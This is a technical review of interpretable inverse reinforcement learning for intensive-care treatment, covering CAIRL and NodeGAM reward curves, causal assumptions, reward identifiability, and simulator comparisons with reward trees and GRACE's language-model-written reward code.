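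CAIRL uses two recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. One estimates the doctors' probabilities from the patient's history, and the other learns from the weighted records to predict the next state. In principle, a prediction model that is given every relevant fact and can fit any pattern doesn't need the weights, because it compares severely ill patients only with each other. Actual models tend to smooth over rare combinations, and the weights make those combinations count for more. The weights also make the result depend heavily on a few records, such as the 25 untreated patients in the table, who count as 175.

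The correction may not have been enough. Chang and colleagues found that CAIRL's policy gave higher doses than the doctors did, and they suspect that it takes a larger dose to change the state the prediction model predicts.

### Three assumptions about the records

The predictions are only trustworthy if the records satisfy three assumptions, which are standard in causal inference.

*Consistency* means that the recorded next state is the outcome of the recorded treatment. This fails if one label covers different treatments. A "medium" vasopressor dose could be an infusion that ran for the whole two hours or a stronger one that began ten minutes before the end, and the blood pressure at the next step would differ. Consistency also depends on the length of the step. Chang and colleagues chose two hours because fluids and vasopressors should take effect within that time, and they note that slower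 treatments would need different time steps.

*Overlap* means that every treatment has some chance of being chosen for every kind of patient. If doctors always give a vasopressor at a pressure of 40, the data contain no untreated patient with that pressure. The network will still make a prediction for such a patient, but it has to extrapolate from milder cases. Large weights are some warning of this, since the weights grow without limit as the doctors' probability of choosing a treatment approaches zero.

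The assumption of *no hidden confounders* is that the data include everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Suppose a doctor notices cold, mottled skin, suspects that the patient is about to deteriorate, and starts a vasopressor. If nobody recorded the state of the skin, the data show only that patients on the drug do worse than patients with similar records who aren't on it. Weighting doesn't help, because the probabilities are estimated from the same incomplete data.

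This could reverse a reward curve. If the model wrongly predicts that vasopressors lower blood pressure, doctors who keep giving them will appear to want low blood pressure. The records alone can't rule this out, though the title of *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that researchers are still looking for ways to estimate how much is missing from them.

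### Decision trees that each use one feature

The discriminator trains against a policy that keeps changing, so its reward function has to adapt in small steps. Neural networks do this by gradient descent, but GAMs built from ordinary decision trees can't. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) addresses this with NodeGAM, a GAM made of "soft" decision trees that can be trained by gradient descent.

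A decision tree compares features with thresholds and outputs a number. For example, a tree could output −1 when MAP is below 65, +1 when it is between 65 and 100, and 0.2 when it is above 100. The sum of many such trees is a step function of MAP that can approximate almost any curve. The whole model is additive as long as no tree uses more than one feature.

Two parts of an ordinary tree prevent gradient descent, because they jump from one option to another instead of changing gradually:

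1. The choice of feature. A NodeGAM tree starts with a weighted mixture of all the features. During training, a setting called the temperature falls to zero, which gradually pushes the weight of one feature to 1 and the others to 0. Every level of the tree uses the same feature.
2. The threshold. A smooth ramp replaces the sudden jump, so a pressure just under 65 can count as partly above it.

NodeGAM can also stack trees in layers, with later trees using the outputs of earlier ones. This could mix features, so a gate multiplies each connection by the overlap between the two trees' feature weights. When training has reduced each tree to a single feature, the overlap is 1 if the trees use the same feature and 0 otherwise.

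The program draws the curve for lactate by varying lactate, holding everything else fixed and recording how much the output changes. It then centres the curve on zero.

The staircase shape can reveal problems in the data that a smoother curve would hide. In a model of the risk of death in intensive care, the curve for the PF ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs oxygenate the blood, dropped sharply at 332. Staff usually don't measure this ratio in healthier patients, and the researchers had filled in the missing values with the average, 332, which placed a group of low-risk patients at exactly that point. A GAM made of smooth splines instead showed a broad dip between about 300 and 600, which a doctor could easily mistake for a real physiological effect.

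NodeGAM isn't clearly more accurate than older GAMs on datasets of ordinary size. On eight such datasets, NodeGAM, splines and a GAM made of conventional trees performed about equally well. NodeGAM's main advantage for CAIRL is that it can be part of a discriminator.

### Fitting the reward and the policy together

With g applied to the next state and a discount factor of 1, as in the hospital experiment, the log-odds that a decision is the doctor's are

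$$\log\frac{D}{1-D} = g(s') + h(s') - h(s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Both g and h are NodeGAMs, but the curves that clinicians inspect are those of g. One round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded steps, each with a state, the doctor's treatment and the next state.
2. Let the current policy choose treatments for the same states, and predict the next state for each.
3. Adjust g and h so that the log-odds rise for the doctors' decisions and fall for the policy's.
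4. Improve the policy, using g as the reward.

The comparison in step 3 is somewhat unfair because the doctors' next states are real measurements, while the policy's are predictions, which usually vary less. The discriminator could learn that extreme readings occur mainly in real data and give them a high reward for that reason alone. Chang and colleagues added random noise to both sets to stabilise the training, and this may also make the difference harder to detect. They trained the prediction network with an error measure that gave more varied states than the usual squared error.

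In step 4, CAIRL uses *soft Q-learning*. It trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the long-run value of treatment a in state s, by matching each estimate to the reward of the next state plus the value of what follows. The policy then chooses each treatment with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α). If α is 0.5, a treatment whose Q is 1 higher than another's is about seven times as likely to be chosen.

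The network learns from the doctors' recorded steps and from simulated ones, which get half the weight. The simulation never goes more than one step beyond a recorded state, because prediction errors would build up. When the policy chooses the same treatment as the doctor, CAIRL uses the recorded next state instead of a predicted one.

Finally, CAIRL penalises the policy for differing from a network that imitates the doctors. The penalty is strongest at the start and shrinks to zero halfway through training.

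### Where the accuracy comes from

Chang and colleagues removed parts of CAIRL one at a time and measured *action matching*, the share of recorded decisions in which the policy's preferred treatment matches the doctor's.

| Version | Action matching |
|---|---|
| Full CAIRL | 74.7% |
| Without smoothed labels in the discriminator | 74.6% |
| Without h | 74.5% |
| Without input noise | 74.4% |
| Without the imitation penalty | 12.9% |

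Choosing at random among 16 treatments would match the doctors' choice about 6 per cent of the time, and CAIRL without the penalty does only about twice as well. A policy that only imitates the doctors, without using a reward, comes within three percentage points of the full method, so most of the accuracy seems to come from imitation. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can score well purely because of the penalty and early stopping.

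A more favourable interpretation is that the penalty simply keeps the policy and the discriminator stable until the reward is good enough to guide the policy. The two depend on each other, so a bad start could ruin both. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to train a new policy on the finished reward, without any imitation, and measure how often its choices match the doctors'.

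The simulated sepsis task in the same paper comes closer to this, because Chang and colleagues could compute the best policy for each reward exactly and didn't need the penalty. For the hospital data, 74.7 per cent is weak evidence that the curves are right.

Removing h changes what the curves of g mean, because they then have to reflect the patient's prospects as well as what the doctors want. But it lowers action matching by only 0.2 percentage points, which is another reason not to rely on that measure.

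### Value curves show prospects, not goals

Emedom-Nnamdi, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Additive Value Functions*, use additive curves for the value instead of the reward. They studied 67 patients recovering from spine surgery, whose phones recorded their movements and asked them every day to rate their pain from 0 to 10. The researchers chose the reward themselves, as minus the pain score. The action was whether the patient took more steps that day than their median before surgery. With a discount factor of 0.5, the model estimates

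$$Q(s,a,x) = g_a(x) + \sum_j f_{j,a}(s_j, x)$$

where x is a feature chosen for closer study, such as age or days since surgery. The function g_a is the curve for x under action a, and each f is a surface that combines x with one other feature. To fit the model, they require each day's value to equal that day's reward plus the discounted value of the next day. They repeat the fit at many values of x, each time giving more weight to days with a similar x, and a penalty removes terms that contribute little.

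The first test of the curves was a simulation with ten features, only two of which affected the reward. Averaging the returns of 100 simulated runs gave a separate estimate of the correct curves. The fitted curves generally had the right shape where data were plentiful, with some bias for complicated functions. Where data were sparse, the curves shrank towards zero, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the feature has no effect.

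Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues also compared the resulting policies with policies from four neural-network methods. The additive model did better when x was the feature that explained most of the reward. With a less suitable x, it did about as well when trained on 100 episodes and worse when trained on 1,000.

Among the surgery patients, walking more than before the operation was associated with less pain at every age and stage of recovery. The difference was largest in the first days after surgery, which fits the usual advice to start moving early. Long-run pain was worst in middle age, as earlier research found. The curve for distance travelled improved beyond 150 km a day, but the researchers attribute this to a few patients who travelled a lot and reported little pain. The curves have no error bars, and the researchers caution against treating the results as significant without them.

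In the value curve, more time at home went with more pain. Time at home is not part of the reward, so its reward curve would be flat. Staying at home still predicts pain, probably because some patients stayed in when they were in pain. In intensive care, a value curve could similarly fall as lactate rises even if the doctors cared only about blood pressure, as long as high lactate tends to precede low pressure. A clinician who compares a value curve with medical knowledge is therefore checking a forecast, whereas a reward curve is a claim about what someone wants.

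Value also depends on the actions that follow, so the same reward can produce different value curves. When Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues treated the number of steps as a continuous action, the curve rose with the number of steps if patients kept behaving as before, but was nearly flat if they followed the improved policy afterwards.

A value curve can't show that the reward left something out, even if the curve is perfectly accurate. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compared a reward for pain relief alone with one that also counted survival. Only the combined reward produced policies associated with lower mortality, though the effects were modest. Value curves for the pain-only reward would predict pain accurately but wouldn't show that survival was missing.

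An additive reward doesn't guarantee an additive value. If a policy chooses actions based on one feature, and those actions affect another, the second feature's future depends on the first. Treatment decisions in a hospital nearly always work this way. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues state that the value in their simulation is additive for any policy. This is true of the random policy they used to test the curves, because each feature develops independently of the others under it, but it need not be true of policies that link features through their actions.

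This could be a problem for CAIRL, whose h is also a sum of curves. If the true value contains interactions that h can't represent, g may absorb some of the difference. A clinician looking at g's curves could then mistake part of a patient's prognosis for one of the doctors' goals.

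## How much of the reward can behaviour reveal?

Data from more patients would correct some errors in a reward curve, but others would remain however much data there was, because different rewards can lead to exactly the same treatment decisions. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited records of the doctors' behaviour would be enough to determine it. Most rewards are not fully identifiable, so a curve can look right or wrong to a specialist for reasons unrelated to what the doctors wanted.

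### Constants and scale

If an analyst raises the whole MAP curve by 5 and lowers the whole lactate curve by 5, every patient's reward stays the same, but the graphs now seem to show that doctors are pleased with any blood pressure and unhappy with any lactate level. Centring each curve on zero prevents this.

The scale of the reward is harder to determine from behaviour. Doubling every reward wouldn't change the choices of a doctor who always picks the best treatment. It would make a doctor who sometimes errs more consistent, but an analyst can't tell whether that consistency comes from larger rewards or from a lower tendency to err. Two rewards fitted to the same records can therefore differ by a constant factor and still describe the same preferences, so the analyst has to rescale them before comparing them.

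Chang and colleagues use two rules for this. In their simulated sepsis task, where they know the true reward, they shift each model's average reward to zero and multiply all its curves by a single number a, chosen to minimise

$$\sum_j \sum_v c(v)\,\big|f_j^{\text{true}}(v) - a f_j(v)\big|$$

where c(v) is how often the value v of feature j occurs in the expert's data. Whatever difference remains is the model's distance from the truth.

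The hospital data have no true reward, so a is chosen to bring the highest and lowest points of the linear model's curves as close as possible to those of the GAM's curves, in total across all features. This puts both models in a similar range, so similar heights in the plots are no evidence that the models agree. The relative heights of one model's curves are still meaningful because they all share the same a. A curve that slopes the wrong way also remains wrong, because multiplying it by a positive number can't reverse its slope.

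### Potential shaping

A more serious ambiguity arises because rewards accumulate over time. Take any function Φ of the patient's state, called a *potential*, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If Φ rises with blood pressure and γ is close to 1, the extra term is roughly a bonus for every rise in pressure and an equal penalty for every fall. Over a long stay, the extra terms add up to

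$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because every Φ except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. (If the stay has a fixed end, Φ must be zero in the final state.) The doctor has no influence over the state in which the patient arrives, so this change, known as *potential shaping*, leaves the best policy as it was. One analyst could conclude that doctors want a pressure above 65, another that they also like to see it rise, and the same records would support both.

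Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that there is no other ambiguity if the reward may depend on the state and the action in any way. They assume the same kind of imperfect expert as AIRL, with a known noise level λ. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy π and has v as the value of each state:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a]$$

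The records determine the policy π, but v can take any value in each state. Chang and colleagues' sepsis simulator, for example, has 1,440 states and 8 actions, so a reward consists of 11,520 numbers. The eight action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only seven independent numbers per state, or 10,080 in total. This leaves 1,440 numbers undetermined, one for each state. Kang points out that econometricians proved an equivalent result in 2002 for models of how people make choices over time.

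Noise in the expert's choices helps reveal the reward. If the expert were perfect, the records would show which action is best but not by how much. Even a constant reward would fit them, because it makes all actions equally good.

Any reward in this family works for predicting what the same doctors will do in the same hospital. The choice matters in another hospital, because the average over s′ in the formula is based on the first hospital. If a drug has a different effect in the second, the terms no longer cancel. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to all slightly different environments, with any safety limits, only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. This weakens the argument that a reward is more portable than a policy, at least for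 rewards learned without further restrictions.

Economists often add such a restriction by fixing the reward of one action in advance. Kang describes a model of when to replace bus engines in which the cost of a new engine is given and only the rest of the reward has to be estimated from the data. A hospital version could set the reward for giving no treatment to zero in every state. That would make the reward unique, but it would also give an untreated patient the same reward at a pressure of 40 as at 80, removing the difference a clinician wants to check.

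Comparing experts in different circumstances requires no such convention. Cao and colleagues prove that two experts with the same reward are enough to determine it up to a constant, if their discount factors or the effects of their actions differ in a suitable way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a check on the rank of a matrix. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, where a random move replaced the chosen one 20 per cent of the time in one version and 40 per cent in the other. The condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. Two hospitals with different drugs could provide such a comparison if their doctors had the same goals, but the analyst would have to assume that they did.

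### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Since shaping doesn't change the best policy, Jenner and Gleave search for the potential that makes a learned reward easiest to read, and plot the shaped reward instead of the original. They write the shaping term with the actual next state rather than an average, so it cancels in any environment.

One measure of readability is the average size of the reward, which favours rewards close to zero almost everywhere. The other is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. The potential is a table or a small neural network, adjusted by gradient descent. The learned reward can be any program that returns a number.

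The first test used a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere. Added shaping disguised this reward. The shaping was either based on the distance to the goal or random, and the random shaping made the picture of the reward unreadable. In both cases, the method recovered something close to the original reward. It also did so when the original reward favoured a diagonal path to the goal.

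Learned rewards were much harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained some rewards for the same grids on simulated preferences and others on demonstrations, using AIRL. After simplification, the preference-based rewards still looked very noisy, although the goal tended to be somewhat easier to see. The AIRL rewards were even further from the true reward. In mountain car, a standard control task, simplification made two preference-based rewards clearly simpler but again left some noise.

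When the researchers added simple shaping to the true mountain-car reward, their method removed the shaping completely. The noise it couldn't remove from the learned rewards is therefore probably real error. This means the method can help a reader judge whether a strange-looking reward is strange only in form.

It is also biased, because it returns the simplest reward in the family, which isn't necessarily the one the expert had in mind. It could even make an additive reward harder to interpret, because an unrestricted potential can mix all the features. Limiting the potential to a sum of curves would avoid this, but the reader would have two graphs per feature, one for the current state and one for the next.

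### What the form of the reward settles

Restricting the reward's form beforehand also reduces the ambiguity. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on both the current state and the next, but CAIRL's reward depends only on the next. Adding the shaping term for most potentials would therefore produce a reward that CAIRL can't represent.

Some ambiguity remains because a doctor chooses a treatment, not a next state, so only the average over the possible next states affects the decision. Suppose w is a function of the state whose average at the next step is the same for every treatment, and call this average m(s). Adding w(s′) − γm(s′) to the reward keeps it a function of the next state. On average, w(s₁) contributes m(s₀), and each later w term, once discounted, cancels the −γm term from the step before, so every policy gains the same total, m(s₀).

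Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward depends only on the state, the expert's policy determines it up to a constant exactly when every function like w is constant. The same is true of a reward that depends only on the next state, because the two kinds of reward are equivalent for this purpose.

The condition can fail, for example, when steps alternate between day and night. Adding 1 to every daytime reward and subtracting 1/γ from every night-time reward then changes no decisions, because each daytime bonus is cancelled by the following night's discounted penalty.

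Kang's June 2026 analysis adds two conditions to those in Fu and colleagues' proof for AIRL. The records must cover the states well enough, and training must reach its exact equilibrium. If any condition fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. Intensive care fails at least the condition that outcomes be certain, since the same dose can affect two similar patients differently. When outcomes are uncertain, the treatments' effects must also be varied enough, which AIRL can't ensure. Chang and colleagues note that CAIRL has the same theoretical basis as AIRL but needs extra assumptions, so its hospital curves have no such guarantee.

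Additivity narrows the possibilities further, because any change to the reward must also be a sum of curves. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed functions. Curves made of steps at fixed thresholds have this form. If no nonzero sum of this kind equals a shaping term, the expert's policy determines the reward completely. The test requires leaving out the overall constant, because a constant is itself a shaping term.

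A computer can check this directly for a small simulator. In a hospital, the analyst can only estimate how patients respond to treatment, and Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in these estimates can change the result of such rank tests.

### Features that treatment can't change

Suppose an analyst included the outdoor temperature as a feature in the hospital reward. Doctors may well prefer warm days, but none of their treatments can bring one about. If z is the outdoor temperature and f is its curve, the curve contributes

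$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(z_t)\Big] = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[f(z_t)]$$

to the expected return. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the policy π, so the doctors' decisions would be the same whether f rises, falls or zigzags. Additivity makes this worse, if anything, because it gives the feature a graph of its own that looks just as meaningful as the others.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can resolve this ambiguity. In one of their examples, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. With 400 states and two levels of volatility, the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed to determine the reward up to a constant.

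They then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities, namely sales, existing capital and new investment. The rank rose to the required 803, and they recovered the weights exactly. This works because sales depend on productivity and capital together, so none of the three quantities is a function of productivity alone. A GAM with a separate productivity curve would bring back the ambiguity.

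CAIRL avoids the clearest cases by excluding fixed traits such as age from the reward. But its 29 measurements include some that fluids and vasopressors probably change very little within two hours, such as bilirubin, a marker of liver function. For these, the records contain a weak signal at best. If a drug changes a laboratory value by 0.01, the curve has a slope of 1 and the noise level is 1, the curve moves the probability of an evenly balanced choice from 50 to 50.25 per cent. This shift would reach twice its standard error after about 160,000 such decisions.

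Something similar may have happened in Chang and colleagues' sepsis simulation. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a linear true reward, the linear version of CAIRL learned a glucose slope with the wrong sign. Its policy still earned a return of 0.343, against 0.345 for the best possible policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same model recovered the true reward almost exactly. A possible explanation is that treatments affect glucose slowly, so an expert who heavily discounts the future has little reason to act on glucose.

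For the same reason, a flat curve could mean either that the doctors don't care about a measurement, or that they care a great deal but can't change it with the treatments in the data.

### Correlated features

Features that move together cause an ambiguity that has nothing to do with time. Suppose systolic pressure, the peak pressure of each heartbeat, were always equal to MAP plus 30. A reward with a slope of 1 for MAP and 0 for systolic pressure and another with slopes of 2 and −1 would give

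$$1\cdot\text{MAP} + 0\cdot(\text{MAP}+30) = \text{MAP}$$

$$2\cdot\text{MAP} - 1\cdot(\text{MAP}+30) = \text{MAP} - 30$$

The two differ only by a constant, so they fit any records equally well. But a clinician would accept the first and reject the second, which makes high systolic pressure look harmful. The problem is larger with curves than with lines, because the analyst could add any function of MAP to one curve and subtract the matching function from the other. Statisticians call this *concurvity*.

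The problem is realistic, since CAIRL's measurements include MAP, systolic pressure and diastolic pressure (the lowest pressure between beats). MAP is roughly a third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic, so raising the MAP slope by 3 and lowering the systolic slope by 1 and the diastolic slope by 2 would barely change the total. The measurements also include haemoglobin and haematocrit, which usually rise and fall together.

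Chang and colleagues attribute their linear model's reversed slopes to sign flips, which are an example of this, but sign flips can't explain every reversal. In the simulation with the wrong glucose slope, the true reward was linear, so the model had no curvature to compensate for.

A GAM's curves can bend, which creates more ways for a change in one curve to offset a change in another. If two features are closely but not perfectly correlated, one division of the reward between them may fit the records only slightly better than others. The fitting procedure can then influence which division is chosen, so different GAM algorithms may produce different curves from the same data. Reading the curves together helps. In the example above, a patient whose MAP and systolic pressure both rise by 10 gains 10 in reward under either version, and that sum can be learned from the records.

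The latest theory takes this into account in how it measures error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, again study rewards that are weighted sums of fixed functions. If θ̂ is the list of estimated weights and θ* the list that would fit best with unlimited data, their measure of error is

$$(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^{\top} H\, (\hat\theta - \theta^*)$$

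The matrix H describes how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from θ* in each direction. The squared error in the estimated weights provably shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded courses of treatment, so four times as many courses would roughly halve the error. In general, no method can do much better than this rate.

The guarantee covers only what the records can reveal. Raising the slope for MAP and lowering the one for systolic pressure by the same amount doesn't worsen the fit, so H gives this error zero weight, however large it is. H also gives zero weight to errors in the curve of a feature that no treatment affects. The guarantee also assumes that the analyst knows how the environment responds to actions, but a hospital analyst has to estimate this from the same records.

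### When the model of the expert is wrong

All of these results depend on knowing how the expert turns a reward into decisions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any model of this process will be wrong to some degree, since building a complete one would mean answering many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. They study three common models, one of a perfect expert and two of experts who choose with some randomness. For each, they derive the exact conditions under which real behaviour can differ from the model without leading to a faulty reward.

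Most IRL methods assume a constant discount factor and indifference to risk, but people tend to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and are often sensitive to risk. In a 2021 study that Skalse and Abate review, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of the expert can cause large errors in the learned reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that learning both the reward and the model of the expert from the same records always leaves degenerate solutions, even with a preference for simple explanations. For instance, a doctor who always chooses the best treatment according to some reward behaves exactly like one who always chooses the worst treatment according to the negative of that reward. Ruling out the second interpretation requires an assumption about the doctor's competence.

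A single wrong number, such as the discount factor, can distort a curve. CAIRL's hospital experiment uses a discount factor of 1, which may be wrong. Suppose the doctors discount by 0.9 per step and regard an immediate benefit of 1 as an even trade for a certain harm ten steps later. Since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35, the harm must be about −2.9 on their scale. An analyst who assumes no discounting would infer −1. A curve for slowly developing damage would then be about a third as steep as it should be, though it would still slope in the right direction.

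Rules that limit what doctors may do can also mislead the analyst. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two actions that have rewards of 0 and 2. Their noisy expert would normally choose the better action 88 per cent of the time, but a safety limit caps it at 75 per cent. An analyst who doesn't know about the limit infers a difference of only 1.1 between the two rewards. An analyst who knows about it can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because every larger difference leads to the same behaviour. If a hospital rationed a drug, its doctors could appear less convinced of the drug's benefits than they are.

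Collecting more records doesn't correct such errors. The 1/n result of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour still holds when no reward in the chosen class explains the expert's behaviour, but the estimates then converge to whichever reward fits best under the wrong assumptions.

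## How much accuracy does a readable reward give up?

To measure how much accuracy a readable reward gives up, researchers need to know the true reward, so they use simulators in which they write it themselves. They can compare the recovered reward with the true one, and they can train a policy on the recovered reward and score that policy by the true one.

### A sepsis simulator with a known reward

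Chang and colleagues tested CAIRL on a coarse simulation of sepsis. Each state includes the patient's heart rate, systolic pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, each with two to five possible values such as "low", "normal" and "high". It also includes whether the patient has diabetes and which of three treatments are on, for a total of 1,440 states and 8 actions.

They defined two true rewards. In the first, each measurement has a curve that peaks at its normal level. Systolic pressure, for example, contributes −1.2 when low, 0 when normal and −0.6 when high, and the five glucose levels contribute −0.8, −0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.8. The second reward is linear and makes little medical sense, since it keeps rising with glucose. For each reward, they computed the best policy exactly and recorded 5,000 courses of treatment under it, each with up to 20 steps. They then tried to recover the reward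 from these records with several IRL methods. The records also included a feature of pure noise.

The table gives results for three versions of CAIRL with a discount factor of 0.9. The returns use the true reward, and the distance is defined in the previous section.

| Form of the learned reward | Return (true reward curved) | Distance from true curves | Return (true reward linear) | Distance from true lines |
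|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | −0.894 | 0.282 | 1.682 | 0.073 |
| Neural network | −0.947 | – | 1.687 | – |
| Linear | −6.449 | 0.471 | 1.698 | 0.016 |
| Expert | −0.883 | 0 | 1.708 | 0 |

When the true reward is curved, the GAM comes within 0.011 of the expert, which is less than the spread between its own repeated runs. The neural network does slightly worse. It could represent the same reward, but it has to learn from the data that the features don't interact, whereas the GAM assumes this. The linear model does much worse. When the true reward is linear, all three are close to the expert. In this test, then, the GAM's readable curves did not reduce performance.

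A straight line can favor the wrong level of systolic pressure. With equal weight on the three levels, the best-fitting line rises by 0.3 per level. A policy that maximizes this line drives pressure high and receives a true reward of −0.6 at every step, when normal pressure would give 0. The best-fitting line for glucose is flat, so it gives the policy no incentive to control glucose.

The GAM's curves are less accurate than its return suggests. The linear version's lines were nearly flat, so its distance of 0.471 is roughly what an uninformative reward would get, and the GAM's 0.282 is only about 40 per cent lower. A policy can be nearly perfect as long as the reward ranks the treatments correctly, and a perfect expert's choices reveal little more than that ranking. The shapes were mostly right, though. Only CAIRL's GAM put the peak of the glucose curve in the correct place. The models that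 missed it included a GAM trained with AIRL, which rewards current states.

Both true rewards were sums of single-feature terms, which a GAM can reproduce exactly. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy a linear reward loses when the true reward is nonlinear, but it can't show how well a GAM handles interactions between features. The physician's reward in *POPCORN*, where urine output changes how much low blood pressure matters, would have been a harder test. CAIRL's task was also easier than it would be in a hospital, because it could use the simulator itself to predict the next state.

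Some readable reward forms lose accuracy on hospital data. Chang and colleagues report that iAIRL, an earlier method, matched 64 per cent of the doctors' decisions, compared with 71 per cent for a neural network. iAIRL modelled only five features and gave a value to each combination of feature ranges.

### Trees of rules

A decision tree can represent interactions directly. In the earlier pressure and lactate example, a tree would split first on whether the pressure is low and then on whether the lactate is high. Its four end points, or *leaves*, would hold the true rewards of 0, −1, −1 and −4.

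Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, used a single tree as the whole reward. They wanted to capture what makes a fast jet pilot's flying good, which experts can often recognise but not explain. In their simulator, a jet has to join another jet's flight path, chase a jet that turns at random, or approach a runway. The tree can use 30 features, such as distance, altitude and roll. It learns from comparisons between pairs of flights:

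1. The Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into a total score for each flight.
2. Each flight's score is spread evenly over its time steps. The reward of a leaf is the average over all the steps that fall into it.
3. The tree grows one split at a time. Each new split is the one that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted.
4. A pruning stage removes splits that aren't worth the extra leaves.

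A planning program flies the jet according to the current tree, and its flights provide new material for comparison.

No pilots took part. A synthetic "oracle", a reward that the researchers wrote by hand, made 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights and always preferred the flight with the higher return. Bewley and colleagues then measured how much of the gap between a random policy and one that uses the true reward was lost by using the learned reward. A loss of 0 means that the learned reward works as well as the true one, and a loss of 1 means that it is no better than flying at random. These are the medians of ten runs:

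| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

Trees with about 20 leaves therefore gave up 4 to 12 per cent of the gap compared with neural networks. The negative number means the network's reward produced better flying than the true reward did, possibly because it guided the planner more effectively.

The trees did worst on the first task, where the true reward is linear and a tree has to approximate a slope with steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees catch up with networks as the true reward becomes more complex, but they say this needs further experiments, since three tasks are too few to establish it.

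As in the sepsis simulator, all three true rewards are sums of single-feature terms. The one for the chase is

$$r = -\big(|d - 20| + 10\,e + 5\,\rho + 100\cdot[\text{altitude} < 50]\big)$$

where d is the distance to the other jet, e is the error in keeping it in the line of sight, ρ is the roll angle, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A GAM could represent this with four curves. A tree that distinguishes just two levels of each feature needs 16 leaves, and with five levels it needs 625. The experiments thus gave trees a kind of reward that doesn't suit them, and never tested the interactions at which they should be good.

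The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves, few enough to check by hand. It contained the altitude limit of 50, and the jet broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But the smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3, so it could not represent the ideal distance of 20. It also used features that the true reward ignores. One leaf gave a high reward to a position more than 73 away from the target because the leaf contained only one time step, which came from one of the best flights and had been given an equal share of that flight's score. An error in a neural network would be very hard to trace this precisely.

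### Rewards written as code

A reward can also be a short computer program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read expert demonstrations and write Python functions that should score expert states highly and other states poorly. A fitness measure based on AIRL's discriminator ranks the programs. The language model then uses examples that a program scored wrongly to rewrite it, and the method keeps the best programs for the next round. In some experiments, the method also trains a policy on the best program and adds the states the policy visits as new examples of what not to reward.

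Sapora and colleagues compared policies trained with different rewards on four simulated robots. The GRACE results below are for programs written by GPT-4o. GAIL and AIRL learned from 200 demonstrations. Scores are average returns under the true reward.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
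| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

The programs did about as well as or better than the neural methods on the first three robots. On the humanoid, which has the most measurements, the programs lost 10 per cent compared with the true reward, while GAIL and AIRL lost nothing. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers.

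GRACE did particularly well in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". With one reward for all the tasks, the agent succeeded 92 per cent of the time, against 95 per cent with the true reward and 31 per cent with GAIL. GRACE used 8 demonstrations per task, while GAIL used 2,000. Some of GRACE's reward programs still got the goal wrong. When the agent had to open two doors in a set order, for example, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order.

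The program that Sapora and colleagues print for the hopper turns out to be additive. Every line adds or subtracts a term that depends on one feature, so anyone could draw it as a GAM. Doing so reveals a mistake. A comment in the code promises a "strong bonus" for negative values of the first two features. For the first feature x, the relevant lines add up to

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} -2x & x \ge 0 \\ 2.5x & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

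This curve peaks at zero and falls on both sides, more steeply on the negative side, so the bonus described in the comments is actually a penalty. Someone who read only the comments would approve a reward that does the opposite, but a graph would make the discrepancy obvious. The features also have numbers instead of names, so a robotics expert would have to look up what each one measures before judging its curve.

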